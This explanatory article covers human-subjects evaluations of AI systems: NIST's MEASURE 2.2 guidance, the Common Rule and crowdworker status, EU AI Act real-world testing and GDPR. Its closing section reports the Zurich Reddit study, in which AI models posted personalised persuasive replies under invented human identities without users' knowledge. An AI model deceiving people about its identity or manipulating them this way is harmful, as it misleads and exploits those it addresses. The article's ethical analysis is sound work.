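# Human-subjects evaluations of AI systems: how studies with human raters are designed, what ethics requires of them, and where they fail

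## What is a human-subjects evaluation, and what does NIST's MEASURE 2.2 ask of it?

A human-subjects evaluation of an AI system is a study in which people provide the evidence about how the system behaves or what it does for its users. Participants may read and judge the system's output, or work with the system while researchers record what they do. Companies, universities and government agencies run these studies because many qualities that matter, such as whether an answer is helpful, offensive or safe to act on, have no agreed formula that a computer could apply.

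Suppose a company has an old and a new version of a chatbot and wants to know which one answers health questions better. It recruits 200 people. Each of them reads 20 pairs of answers, one from each version, and picks the better answer in every pair. They pick the new version in 2,318 of the 4,000 pairs, or 58%, and the company announces that people prefer the new chatbot.

Each of the 200 people is a *rater*, also called an annotator or evaluator. An *item* is whatever a rater judges. In this study it is a pair of answers, but in others it may be a single answer or a whole conversation. A *rating* is one rater's recorded judgement of one item, and this study has 4,000. Researchers call the task a *pairwise comparison* because raters choose between two outputs. The 200 people are the *sample*, and the *population* is everybody the company's claim is about, which the company has not specified.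 "People" could mean all adults in the United States or the patients of one health service, and the same 200 raters might be a decent sample of the first group but a poor one of the second. The company also sampled its questions, since nobody can test every health question a user might type.

Judging outputs is only one of three roles that people can have in an evaluation. The company could instead ask the 200 people to put a health problem of their own to the chatbot, and record what they type, whether they understand the reply and whether they then see a doctor. They would then be users, and the company would be measuring their behaviour instead of their opinion. Or it could turn messages that patients once sent to a clinic into test questions. Those patients would be supplying data, possibly without ever learning that there was a study. The risks differ with the role. A rater may have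 to read disturbing text, a user may follow bad advice, and a stranger may be able to identify somebody from the data. One person can have all three roles at once by typing in a question, reading two replies and choosing between them.

The most familiar use of such studies is comparing models, as in the example. Another is labelling, in which raters read outputs one at a time and mark each as safe or unsafe. If they mark 30 out of 1,000 as unsafe, the developer reports a rate of 3%. In 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests a version of this for systems already in service, by having people annotate denigrating content in a fraction of the real traffic. Researchers also use human ratings to check automatic graders. A grader is software, often itself a language model, that scores outputs far more cheaply than people can. The researchers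 have people rate a few hundred of the same items and count how often the grader agrees with them. NIST describes a similar use when it writes that feedback from the public can help "calibrate and verify traditional measurement methods". Errors in these human ratings affect more than the items rated, because the developer will go on to trust the grader on millions of outputs that no person reads.

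### The AI Risk Management Framework and its sentence on human subjects

NIST states what it expects of these studies in one sentence of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Congress called for such a resource in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it after three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as intended for voluntary use.

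NIST divides the Core, the working part of the framework, into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it assesses and tracks the risks it found while mapping. Under Manage, it decides which risks to treat, with what resources, and whether the system should go ahead. Each function has categories, and each category has numbered subcategories that describe a desired outcome. Measure has 22 subcategories. NIST explains in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions are not a checklist and that an organisation may pick some subcategories and leave others. So a company can truthfully claim to use the framework without having read the sentence on human subjects.

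MEASURE 2.2 is the second of thirteen subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* on evaluating AI systems for "trustworthy characteristics". It reads, "Evaluations involving human subjects meet applicable requirements (including human subject protection) and are representative ..." These are two separate requirements, one about what researchers owe the people in the study and the other about whether the result holds for anyone outside it.

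For the protection of human subjects, "applicable" requirements are rules made by other bodies, and NIST adds none of its own. Federal law requires protection of human subjects in federally funded research, according to NIST's *Measure* page in the online companion to the framework, and some disciplines have their own requirements. The chatbot company pays for its own study, so it has to find out whether any such requirement applies to it. Under the Common Rule, the main US policy on research with human subjects, it is debatable whether a rater even counts as a "human subject". A company to which no requirement applies meets the first half of MEASURE 2.2 without having to do anything to protect its raters.

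The requirement that evaluations be representative is different, because no outside rulebook settles how to meet it. Read literally, the sentence applies to evaluations as a whole, which would include the questions and the conditions of use as well as the people. NIST narrows this in the companion text, where evaluations should reflect "the population within the context of use". In an appendix to the framework, NIST distinguishes end users, who work with a system for some purpose, from affected individuals and communities, who may never use it. If receptionists at a clinic use the chatbot to draft replies to patients, the receptionists are the end users and the patients are the people affected. Receptionists can judge whether a draft saves them time, but only patients can really say whether they understood the reply. Which group is the relevant population depends on what the company wants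 to claim.

Some arithmetic shows how much can hang on this. Say the chatbot is meant for the patients of a health service, half of whom are aged 50 or over. Of the 200 raters, 170 are under 50 and only 30 are older. The younger raters chose the new version in 2,108 of their 3,400 ratings, which is 62%. The older raters chose it in 210 of 600, or 35%. Together that makes the 58% in the announcement. To estimate the preference of the patients, the company should weight each group by its share of the *patients* instead of its share of the raters:

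0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 35% = 48.5%

After the correction, the new chatbot narrowly loses. The correction assumes that the 30 older raters resemble older patients in general, which is a strong assumption about a small group of people who signed up for an online study. Even if the company fully informed all 200 raters and paid them well, its headline result would still be wrong for the population it serves.

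The opposite failure is a study with an excellent sample but no consent. For example, the health service could switch a random half of its patients to the new chatbot and record what they do without telling them. The two demands can also conflict in an ordinary, well-meant study. Researchers have to ask raters about their age, ethnicity or disabilities to check whether the sample matches the population. This creates sensitive records that somebody must protect. When people are free to refuse, those who refuse may also differ from those who stay.

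### What NIST suggests in the Playbook

NIST's AI RMF Playbook, a companion to the framework that is also voluntary, lists suggested actions for each subcategory, including eight for MEASURE 2.2.

Two of them are about consent. Organisations should follow the human-subjects requirements of their institution and discipline when they collect datasets, including those on informed consent and compensation, and they should get informed consent from people whose data they use in testing. Informed consent means that people agree to take part after hearing what the study involves and what its risks are. In the chatbot study, raters would be told what kind of answers they will read, how long the study takes, and what the company will do with their choices. NIST mentions compensation but doesn't suggest a rate or a way to work one out.

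Another action is to analyse how the actual population of "users or data subjects" differs from the intended one, and how likely those differences are to lead to errors and harm. In the example, the company intended the chatbot for patients of all ages but tested it mostly on people under 50. The comparison is simple once somebody has written down the intended population, which the company never did.

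Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results by group as well as on average. NIST gives race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region as examples of groupings. Reporting by group reveals the 62% and the 35%; from the 58% average alone, nobody at the company would suspect a problem. But disaggregation requires many raters. If the company splits its 30 older raters by two genders and four regions, the average cell has fewer than four people, which is too few for a reliable result. A team that wants results by group therefore has to recruit enough raters for each group from the start.

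NIST also suggests "thresholds and alert procedures for dataset representativeness". It gives no numbers, so organisations must choose their own. The chatbot company could have decided before recruiting that the share of raters aged 50 or over must stay within five percentage points of the share among patients. If it had checked after the first 50 sign-ups and found seven older people instead of the 25 or so it needed, it could have changed how it recruited while that was still easy.

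The remaining actions have less to do with raters. NIST recommends that organisations build datasets with experts who know the context of use, and respect intellectual property and privacy rights, including those of the people in the data. It also lists six ways to evaluate how representative data are: looking into the ways a system is already known to fail, checking the quality of the data and the variety of their sources, running public benchmarks, running conventional tests for bias, asking stakeholders for their views, and chaos engineering. Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a running system to see how well it copes, which seems unlikely to show whether 200 raters resemble the patients of a health service.

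After the actions, NIST lists questions that an organisation can answer in its records. Did the people concerned know what the dataset would be used for? Did they consent, and how? Could they revoke that consent later, or for certain uses? If human subjects took part in developing or testing the system, what was done for their safety and wellbeing? These questions go somewhat further than the actions, which don't mention revocable consent or wellbeing.

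NIST acknowledges that it is often difficult and sometimes impossible to collect data or run evaluations that reflect all the conditions a system will operate in. To address this, it recommends tying data collection closely to the system's purpose and setting and involving people from the relevant field. This advice seems sound but limited. A team that cannot sample the whole population can at least state which part its sample covers.

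### What the Generative AI Profile adds

On July 26, 2024, NIST published a supplement to the framework, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). It covers chatbots and other systems that generate text, images or other content. Under MEASURE 2.2, it lists four actions, coded MS-2.2-001 to MS-2.2-004.

MS-2.2-001 and MS-2.2-002 are mostly about content provenance, the record of who or what made a piece of digital content, when, and how it has changed since. Watermarks and metadata are common ways to record it. In MS-2.2-001, NIST suggests that organisations assess and manage statistical biases related to provenance through techniques such as re-sampling, re-weighting or adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it). Re-weighting is the calculation that turned 58% into 48.5% above, so it would suit a study with raters well. But NIST suggests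 it for biases related to provenance, so somebody planning the chatbot study will struggle to apply the action as written. In MS-2.2-002, NIST suggests documenting how an organisation tracks provenance data and how those data interact with privacy and security. This action also covers human subjects, whom NIST suggests protecting by anonymising data, filtering outputs for private information, and removing details that identify a person.

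Under MS-2.2-003, the most directly useful of the four, organisations should give human subjects options to withdraw from a study, or to revoke consent for "present or future use" of their data in generative AI applications. Future use matters because the company in the example could use its 4,000 choices to train the next chatbot to produce answers that people prefer. If a rater withdraws before the training, the company only has to delete 20 rows from a table. Deleting them after the training does not change the chatbot, and NIST does not say what the company owes her in that case.

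In MS-2.2-004, NIST recommends anonymisation, differential privacy or other privacy-enhancing technologies to reduce the risk that someone links AI-generated content to an individual subject. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that researchers usually achieve by adding random noise to what they publish. In its basic form, it ensures that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the researchers choose. A smaller ε limits what anyone can infer about one person more tightly, but makes the results noisier.

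MS-2.2-003 and MS-2.2-004 conflict somewhat, because once the company has truly anonymised its ratings, it can no longer find the 20 that belong to the rater who wants to withdraw them. A workable compromise is to keep a separate key that links names to ratings, tell raters the deadline for withdrawing, and destroy the key on that date. NIST leaves such details to the organisation.

None of the four actions under MEASURE 2.2 deals with who the raters are. NIST covers that under MEASURE 1.3, on independent assessors and outside consultation. It suggests that organisations define the relevant groups when they plan to gather feedback from the public, for instance by demography, expertise or experience with generative AI. It also suggests involving people who are representative of the populations in the context of use, and having the exercise run by people with no direct part in developing the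 same model. For the chatbot company, that means somebody outside the product team should run the comparison.

An appendix to the Profile is even more relevant to studies with raters, because it describes three kinds of "structured public feedback". Participatory methods include focus groups, surveys and small user studies. Field tests examine how people interact with AI-generated information and what they do as a result, in conditions that simulate the real deployment, and may be randomised experiments. In red-teaming, participants try to provoke a system into harmful or faulty output. NIST writes that organisations should follow human-subjects requirements and practices such as informed consent and compensation in all three, and also when they collect feedback from users after a product's release. The appendix is voluntary guidance, but it makes no exception for privately funded work, so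 it applies more widely than MEASURE 2.2, which covers only "applicable" requirements.

### What the guidance leaves out

A team could follow every suggestion under MEASURE 2.2 and still not know how to run the study. The company in the example has to decide what to ask raters. "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer would be safer to follow?" are both reasonable questions, but a rater who likes the warmer answer may think the drier one is safer. The company also has to decide whether raters may call a tie, or whether they should score each answer from 1 to 7 instead of choosing. It could spread its 4,000 ratings over 4,000 pairs with one rater each, 400 pairs with ten raters each, or 20 pairs shown to all 200 raters. If it used only 20 pairs, it would learn a lot about those 20 questions but very little about health questions in general, while 4,000 pairs would cover many more questions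 but never show two raters disagreeing about the same pair. And if six raters out of ten prefer the new answer to some question, the company has to decide whether the other four made a mistake or want something different.

NIST's Playbook entry and the four actions in the Profile give no guidance on rating scales, the number of raters, agreement between them or what to do when raters are wrong. Seven of the eight suggested actions in the Playbook are about datasets, data or data subjects. Annotation comes up once, as something that can make it harder to obtain data that reflect the real setting. The reading list is better and includes Shmueli and colleagues' *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) and Kaushik, Lipton and London's *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022). Both are about people who do paid tasks for AI research, but the actions cover little of this subject.

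This is probably because the entry was written with a different sort of evaluation in mind. The reading list also includes Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. In such an audit, the human subjects are the people in the photographs. The evaluators count errors against labels they already have, and the main danger is that the photographs show too few people from some group. Advice about datasets and data subjects suits this kind of test, but it is a poor fit for studies in which people rate answers that have no correct label, so that their judgement is the measurement.

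NIST mentions the missing topics elsewhere in its guidance. In its general description of the Measure function, it calls for performance assessment with "associated measures of uncertainty", which the bare figure of 58% lacks. MAP 2.3, a subcategory on scientific integrity, covers experimental design and construct validation, which means showing that a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. NIST also suggests, under MS-2.8-002 in the Profile, that organisations document the instructions they give to annotators and red-teamers. This takes almost no effort, and without the instructions an outsider cannot tell what "better" meant to the 200 raters.

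The most demanding suggestion is MS-2.13-001, where NIST recommends measurement error models and estimates of the bias and variance in human feedback. It does not spell out a model. A very simple one for the chatbot study, in which each rater says on a scale how much better the new answer is, would be

rating = true difference in quality + the rater's own leaning + random slip

A rater's leaning might be a preference for long answers, and a random slip might be a click on the wrong button. If several raters judge each item and each rater judges several items, a statistician can estimate how much the leanings vary and how large the slips are. But if all 200 raters lean the same way, say towards answers that sound confident, the statistician cannot separate the shared leaning from true quality, which is a problem for construct validity. To detect the shared leaning, the company needs evidence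 from outside the ratings, such as a doctor's check of the facts.

NIST has since begun to add guidance in separate documents. In August 2026 it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a general method for designing evaluations (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the method has four stages and is meant to let organisations build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Two other NIST efforts deal more with what people do with AI systems than with how they rate them. One is the ARIA programme, and the other is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a system improves people's performance.

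### The revision of the framework

In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, the Trump administration instructed NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST has since posted a notice above the framework that a revised version is in progress.

MEASURE 2.2 contains none of the listed terms. The instruction most clearly targets other parts of the Core, such as GOVERN 3, under which organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in their work on AI risk, and MAP 1.2, under which they assemble demographically diverse teams. Both passages concern the staff who manage the risk, whereas MEASURE 2.2 concerns the people in the evaluation. Its case for representativeness is statistical and doesn't depend on a view of diversity policy. The chatbot company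 got the wrong answer because it had too few older raters. The Playbook entry is more likely to be edited, because NIST recommends there that evaluators break results down by race, gender and ethnicity, and an editor who reads the instruction broadly could remove that recommendation.

In a notice dated December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in its titles instead of "AI". NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework.

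## Are people who rate AI systems human subjects in law?

In the United States, there may well be no "applicable requirements" under MEASURE 2.2 that protect the chatbot company's 200 raters. Federal rules protect a rater only if the study is research, the researchers obtain information about her, and either a federal agency supports the work or the institution has chosen to follow the rules. Most company studies fall outside the rules because no federal agency funds them. University studies are harder to classify because the rules do not define what counts as information "about" a rater.

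### From the Belmont Report to the Common Rule

Between 1932 and 1972, researchers in the Tuskegee Syphilis Study watched the disease progress in 399 poor African-American men. They had recruited the men by promising free health care, but withheld treatment even after an effective one became available. The scandal pushed American universities to formalise research ethics, and in 1978 a national commission set out three principles in the Belmont Report. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) retell this history in *Beyond Fair Pay*, a paper about crowdworkers, who label and rate text for researchers through online platforms that pay per task.

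The first principle, respect for persons, means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means weighing the benefits of the research against its risks. Justice means sharing those benefits and risks fairly among the people who might take part. A team would breach it by sending all its most unpleasant items to workers in poor countries because their labor costs less.

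These principles became the basis of the Common Rule, the policy on human subjects that federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised in 2017. Studies under the revised version have had to follow almost all of it since January 21, 2019, according to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS's copy of the rule is cited as 45 CFR 46. An institutional review board (IRB), usually a university committee, checks proposed studies against the rule.

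Section 46.102 contains the two definitions that matter for raters. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that should hold beyond the case at hand. Since the definition depends on purpose, a study can be research even if nobody ever publishes it. A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator does one of two things:

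- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

An intervention changes something for the person or in her surroundings, for example by giving her a drug or a different chatbot. Interaction is a lower bar, since any communication between investigator and subject counts. Posting a task on a crowdwork platform and collecting the answers is enough, so nearly every study with raters involves interaction. The remaining question is whether the information collected is about the rater.

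Neither definition matters unless the rule applies. The rule covers research that a federal agency "conducts, supports, or otherwise regulates" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). A university with many federal grants could therefore run a privately funded study outside the rule, but its own policy will rarely allow this. Shmueli and colleagues report that virtually all US universities apply the rule to every project with human subjects, whoever funds it.

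A company has no such policy unless it writes one, and US research law generally requires neither review nor consent for an ordinary, privately funded comparison of two chatbots. The Food and Drug Administration, however, requires consent and IRB review for clinical investigations of medical devices even when a company pays, so a company testing the health chatbot on patients would need both if the chatbot counted as a device. Maryland also applies the federal rules to all human-subjects research in the state.

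### Exemptions and who grants them

Many studies involve human subjects but are exempt from most of the Common Rule. One exemption covers surveys, interviews and educational tests. A study qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions, according to a summary by MRDC, the US Army's medical research command. The first is that researchers record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the people who gave them. The second is that disclosing the answers would not expose anyone to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. The third allows answers that are both identifiable and sensitive, but an IRB has to do a limited review of how the team protects privacy.

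A second exemption covers benign behavioural interventions, in which researchers do something to participants and record how they respond. The participants must be adults who agree in advance, and one of the same three conditions must hold. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, be unlikely to have a lasting effect, and include nothing that participants would find offensive or embarrassing. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), a recommendation from the health department's advisory committee on human research, says the exemption is meant for research where IRB review would add little protection.

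Minimal risk is separate from exemption, although people often treat the two as the same. A study has minimal risk if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. If a study has minimal risk but is not exempt, an IRB can give it an expedited review by one or two members instead of the whole board. Even a reading task can exceed minimal risk if the text is disturbing enough.

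Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, write that only an IRB can certify that a study is exempt, and that a researcher who skips this step breaks the rules even if the study would have qualified. This probably reads the federal text too strictly, since the text requires an IRB only for the limited privacy review and otherwise doesn't specify who decides. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) recommends that investigators not decide for themselves, because they have a conflict of interest, and most universities have made that recommendation binding. The guidance that Shmueli and colleagues quote allows either the IRB or an official named by the institution to decide. A university researcher should therefore assume that she has to submit a form, even if she only gets back a letter confirming the exemption.

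### Four studies under the rule

Suppose a university team pays a worker to mark a chatbot's answers about historical dates as correct or incorrect, and plans to publish the error rate. The study is research, and the team interacts with her. But she provides information about the answers rather than about herself. On a strict reading, she is not a human subject, so the study needs no exemption.

IRBs differ in how strictly they read the rule, and Kaushik and colleagues give two examples. Whittier College's IRB advises that interviews about things or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's IRB treats a project as human-subjects research if the researchers interact with participants through a survey or assessment and intend to publish. The worker who checks dates is probably a human subject at Loyola and probably not at Whittier.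 Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk, complicates the question further because it automatically gives researchers the time each worker spent on each task. A team that analyses those times has information about the worker even if it did not set out to collect any.

The raters in the chatbot company's study have a similar-looking task, but they report which answer they prefer. According to University of Washington guidance, which Shmueli and colleagues quote, questions about what people think usually concern the people themselves, unlike questions of fact. The company's announcement that "people prefer the new chatbot" is also a claim about people, and the 200 raters are the sample that supports it. If a university made the same claim from the same data, it would be hard to argue that the raters were merely helping to measure the chatbot. This connects the two halves of MEASURE 2.2,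 because a study whose raters must represent a population is almost always a study about that population. A team that defends its sample as representative can't easily deny that it studied people.

The worker is clearly a human subject if the university team later breaks down its ratings by age and political views, because it is then analysing information about her to learn how people like her judge chatbots. The study probably fits the survey exemption. It meets the anonymity condition if the team never stored her name or platform ID. If the team kept the ID with her political views, it has to consider whether a leak could damage her reputation or job prospects. If it could, as with some political views in some jobs, the study needs the limited review.

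Shmueli and colleagues regard the platform ID itself as identifiable private information, which would make anyone whose ID a researcher stores a human subject. Their reason is that a Mechanical Turk ID is a fixed 14-character string that Amazon has also used for the same person's account elsewhere, so someone who searches the web for an ID from a published dataset could find that person's product reviews and perhaps their name. They recommend replacing the IDs with new codes that nobody can trace back.

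In a third study, a participant chats with a model for 20 minutes and reports her mood before and after. The chat is an intervention, and her mood is information about her. The study may still be exempt if it is a single conversation about holiday plans with an adult who has agreed to it, because that looks benign. Four weeks of daily conversations with lonely people are not brief, and nobody can rule out a lasting effect, so an IRB would have to review the study properly. The exemption is unavailable if the participant is 16. The researchers also can't use it if they tell her that she is chatting with a person, unless she agreed beforehand that they might mislead her. A chat log can identify somebody even without a name attached, because people tell chatbots about their families and illnesses.

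The last study is the most common in industry. A company gives half its users a new version of its chatbot and compares how long the two halves keep using it. The company intervenes by changing the product and obtains information about how its users behave. Shmueli and colleagues write that the definition of research typically doesn't include work in industry settings. That seems too generous, because the definition makes no exception for companies. A test that only decides which version to ship may not aim at generalizable knowledge, but a test that the company writes up as a finding about how people respond to AI surely does. The Common Rule still doesn't apply, because no federal agency funds or regulates the test. If it did apply, the test would get closer scrutiny than the 20-minute mood study, because the exemption for benign interventions requires agreement in advance and the users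 never agreed to take part. An IRB would have to require consent or formally waive it.

Universities can be involved in such tests without the Common Rule applying. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users and measured the emotional content of what those users wrote. A Cornell University professor helped design the study and write it up. Cornell's IRB concluded that it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment and the professor had seen only the results. Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford discuss the case in *Where Are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?* (2016), which NIST lists as reading for MEASURE 2.2. They argue that research ethics took its categories from medicine, including the line between research and ordinary practice, and that these categories fit data science poorly. They also criticised the then-proposed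 revision of the Common Rule for excluding most research on public datasets.

### Information "from" a worker and information "about" her

Kaushik and colleagues discuss the same problem in crowdwork, and accept that crowdworkers are sometimes human subjects. In one of their examples, researchers paid one group of workers $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage, and offered another group an extra $0.15 for each question that fooled an AI model. The workers were human subjects because the researchers compared the two groups' questions to learn how each arrangement affected the workers.

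In most machine learning crowdwork, by contrast, workers label data, and researchers use the labels to train or test a model. Kaushik and colleagues argue that these workers are extra research staff, noting that researchers sometimes do the same task themselves. For example, one team paid crowdworkers to edit texts so that a different label would fit, and a later team made such edits itself. If the task is the same, either both groups are human subjects or neither is, and nobody thinks the researchers were experimenting on themselves. Their edits were information *from* them, which they used to build a research instrument. If supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a human subject, every laboratory assistant in medicine would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues call absurd.

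This argument is convincing for factual labels but less so for preferences, where the researcher and the rater are not interchangeable. The chatbot company would learn little by asking its own engineers which health answer they prefer, so it recruits outsiders because they differ from its staff.

Kaushik and colleagues would leave the protection of workers who count as staff, rather than human subjects, to the law on employment and workplace safety. But platforms generally treat crowdworkers as independent contractors, whom much of US employment law does not cover, so a worker could easily end up protected by neither employment law nor human-subjects rules. Shmueli and colleagues also worry that if every crowdworker were a human subject, the paperwork could have a "chilling effect" on universities, while companies carried on as before. Kaushik and colleagues cite them as suggesting that all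 crowdwork is human-subjects research, but Shmueli and colleagues conclude only that the status of crowdworkers is in some cases "a gray area that is open to interpretation".

The distinction between "from" and "about" also creates what Kaushik and colleagues call a loophole. Suppose one university team collects the 4,000 choices between chatbot answers, along with each rater's age, and trains a model on the choices alone. It then publishes the whole dataset with a random number in place of each rater's identity. On the strict reading, the team analysed nothing about the raters, so it may not need IRB review. A second team downloads the data and studies how older and younger raters differ. It never interacted with the raters and has no identifiable information, so it may not need review either. A single team that did both would have needed at least a decision that the study was exempt.

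Researchers have already divided work in this way. Several groups published language datasets with anonymised worker numbers, and in 2019 Geva, Goldberg and Berant used them to study the workers. They found that models trained on text from some workers did not generalise to text from others, and they trained a model to predict which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues are concerned that anonymising the data protects people from what happens to it later but has no effect on how the first team treated them while collecting it, though they don't accuse anyone of harm here. This matters more when the task is unpleasant. In one project they describe, workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language. Anyone with the full dataset could then study which workers were best at writing offensive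 messages.

They propose adding one word to the Common Rule, so that a person would also be a human subject if an investigator obtains information about her and "releases" it. The first team would then need review, and the second would not as long as it did not try to identify anyone. The change would not stop a single team from filing two protocols, one to collect the data and one to analyse them after removing the names. To address this, they suggest that IRBs review related studies together. They concede that this is awkward in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data.

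The one-word amendment is sensible but would change less than it appears to. The rule already covers use, and an IRB could decide that publishing a dataset counts as using it. The amended sentence would also still contain the phrase "about whom", which is why Kaushik and colleagues ask OHRP to explain it. The amendment would not affect a company that uses its own money to collect and publish ratings.

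### What researchers report

Authors seldom report how they dealt with any of this. Shmueli and colleagues reviewed 6,776 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of those, or 2%, mentioned IRB approval or an exemption. Evaluation, in which workers score or rank text, was the most common kind of task, at 43%. Some of the remaining authors will have had approval without mentioning it, and others had raters who were not human subjects on the strict reading, so the 2% figure doesn't show that the rest broke the rules. But readers can't distinguish these authors from those who never considered the question.

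NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, they state whether their paper describes the risks to study participants, whether they told participants about those risks, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or a local equivalent. They answer "yes", "no" or "NA" (not applicable) and briefly explain why. A "no" with a good reason is acceptable.

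Three teams could run the chatbot study in exactly the same way and give three different answers. A team whose IRB had declared the study exempt would put "yes". Another might put "no" and explain that it needed no approval because the raters only judged text and gave no personal details. The third might put "NA" because it considered its raters annotators, not subjects. That would be a mistake unless the authors had done all the rating themselves, since NeurIPS reserves "NA" for papers with neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. The second and third teams take the same view of the law, and the first team's "yes" may mean only that an administrator read a two-page form. A reader learns more from the justification, especially if it states which body made the decision and what it decided.

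### Real-world testing and data protection in Europe

European law also binds companies that pay for their own studies, but its rules on consent to AI testing are much narrower and concern high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act lets a developer test such a system on people in real-world conditions before putting it on the market, if it first submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan is generally considered approved. A test may last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about people, and it is liable for any damage.

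The people in the test must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests where seeking consent would make the test impossible. Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, they must first be told the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause, its conditions and how long they will take part, their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, how to have the system's decisions reversed, and whom to contact. They receive a dated copy of their consent. Somebody who withdraws can demand the immediate deletion of her personal data, but her withdrawal does not affect "activities already carried out". NIST leaves open what happens if a rater withdraws after a company has trained a model on her choices. Article 60 partly answers this, since she could have her data deleted but probably could not have the training undone. The developer must also obtain any ethics review that EU or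 national law requires.

Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, kept this date and extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. It also allowed member states to permit similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. But it postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Oddly, until December 2027 a company needs an approved plan and applicants' consent to test a hiring system on real applicants, but does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements if it launches the system without such a test.

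Most studies with raters are not real-world tests in this sense, because the Act's definition excludes laboratories and simulated environments. The 200 people who read saved pairs of answers on a website are not using the chatbot for its intended purpose. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, apart from real-world tests, the Act does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market.

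The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more often. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and an online identifier such as a platform ID can be enough to identify someone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data and also information relating to the examiner. A rater's verdict on a chatbot's answer is very similar to an examiner's comment, so European data protection law seems to treat a rating as information about the rater as well as from her, at least while somebody can still link it to her. Researchers then need a legal basis, such as consent, for using the rating, and they face stricter conditions for data on health or political opinions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* treats consent to real-world testing as distinct from consent to the processing of personal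 data, so a company may have to ask for both.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the Common Rule for research outside health care. Universities require ethics review under their own policies, often because funders insist on it. These policies typically cover anyone who takes part in a study, whether or not the data are about that person. Research that recruits patients through the National Health Service generally needs approval from an NHS research ethics committee. A company that pays online raters and works with neither a university nor the NHS usually needs no committee's approval, but it must comply with the UK GDPR.

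## What protection are participants owed?

Researchers have duties to the people in their studies, whether or not a law requires them. They should ask for consent, be honest unless they have a very good reason not to be, explain afterwards whatever they concealed, avoid doing harm, protect participants' data, let them leave and pay them fairly. In the chatbot study with 200 raters, the company could meet most of these duties with a page of clear text and a reasonable budget. The duties are harder to meet when people would behave differently if they knew what the researchers wanted to measure, or when the items are disturbing.

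### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI models write such replies and posted them from accounts that looked human, without the knowledge of the users or the forum's volunteer moderators.

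The researchers describe their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. For "generic" replies, the model saw only the post. For "personalised" replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. For the remaining posts, they used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. In every condition, the software produced 16 candidate replies, a language model picked one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after at least ten minutes. A researcher read each comment to make sure it was not harmful.

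Many comments written under assumed identities passed that check. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account wrote as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another wrote "as a Black man" criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, coded 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience for the writer.

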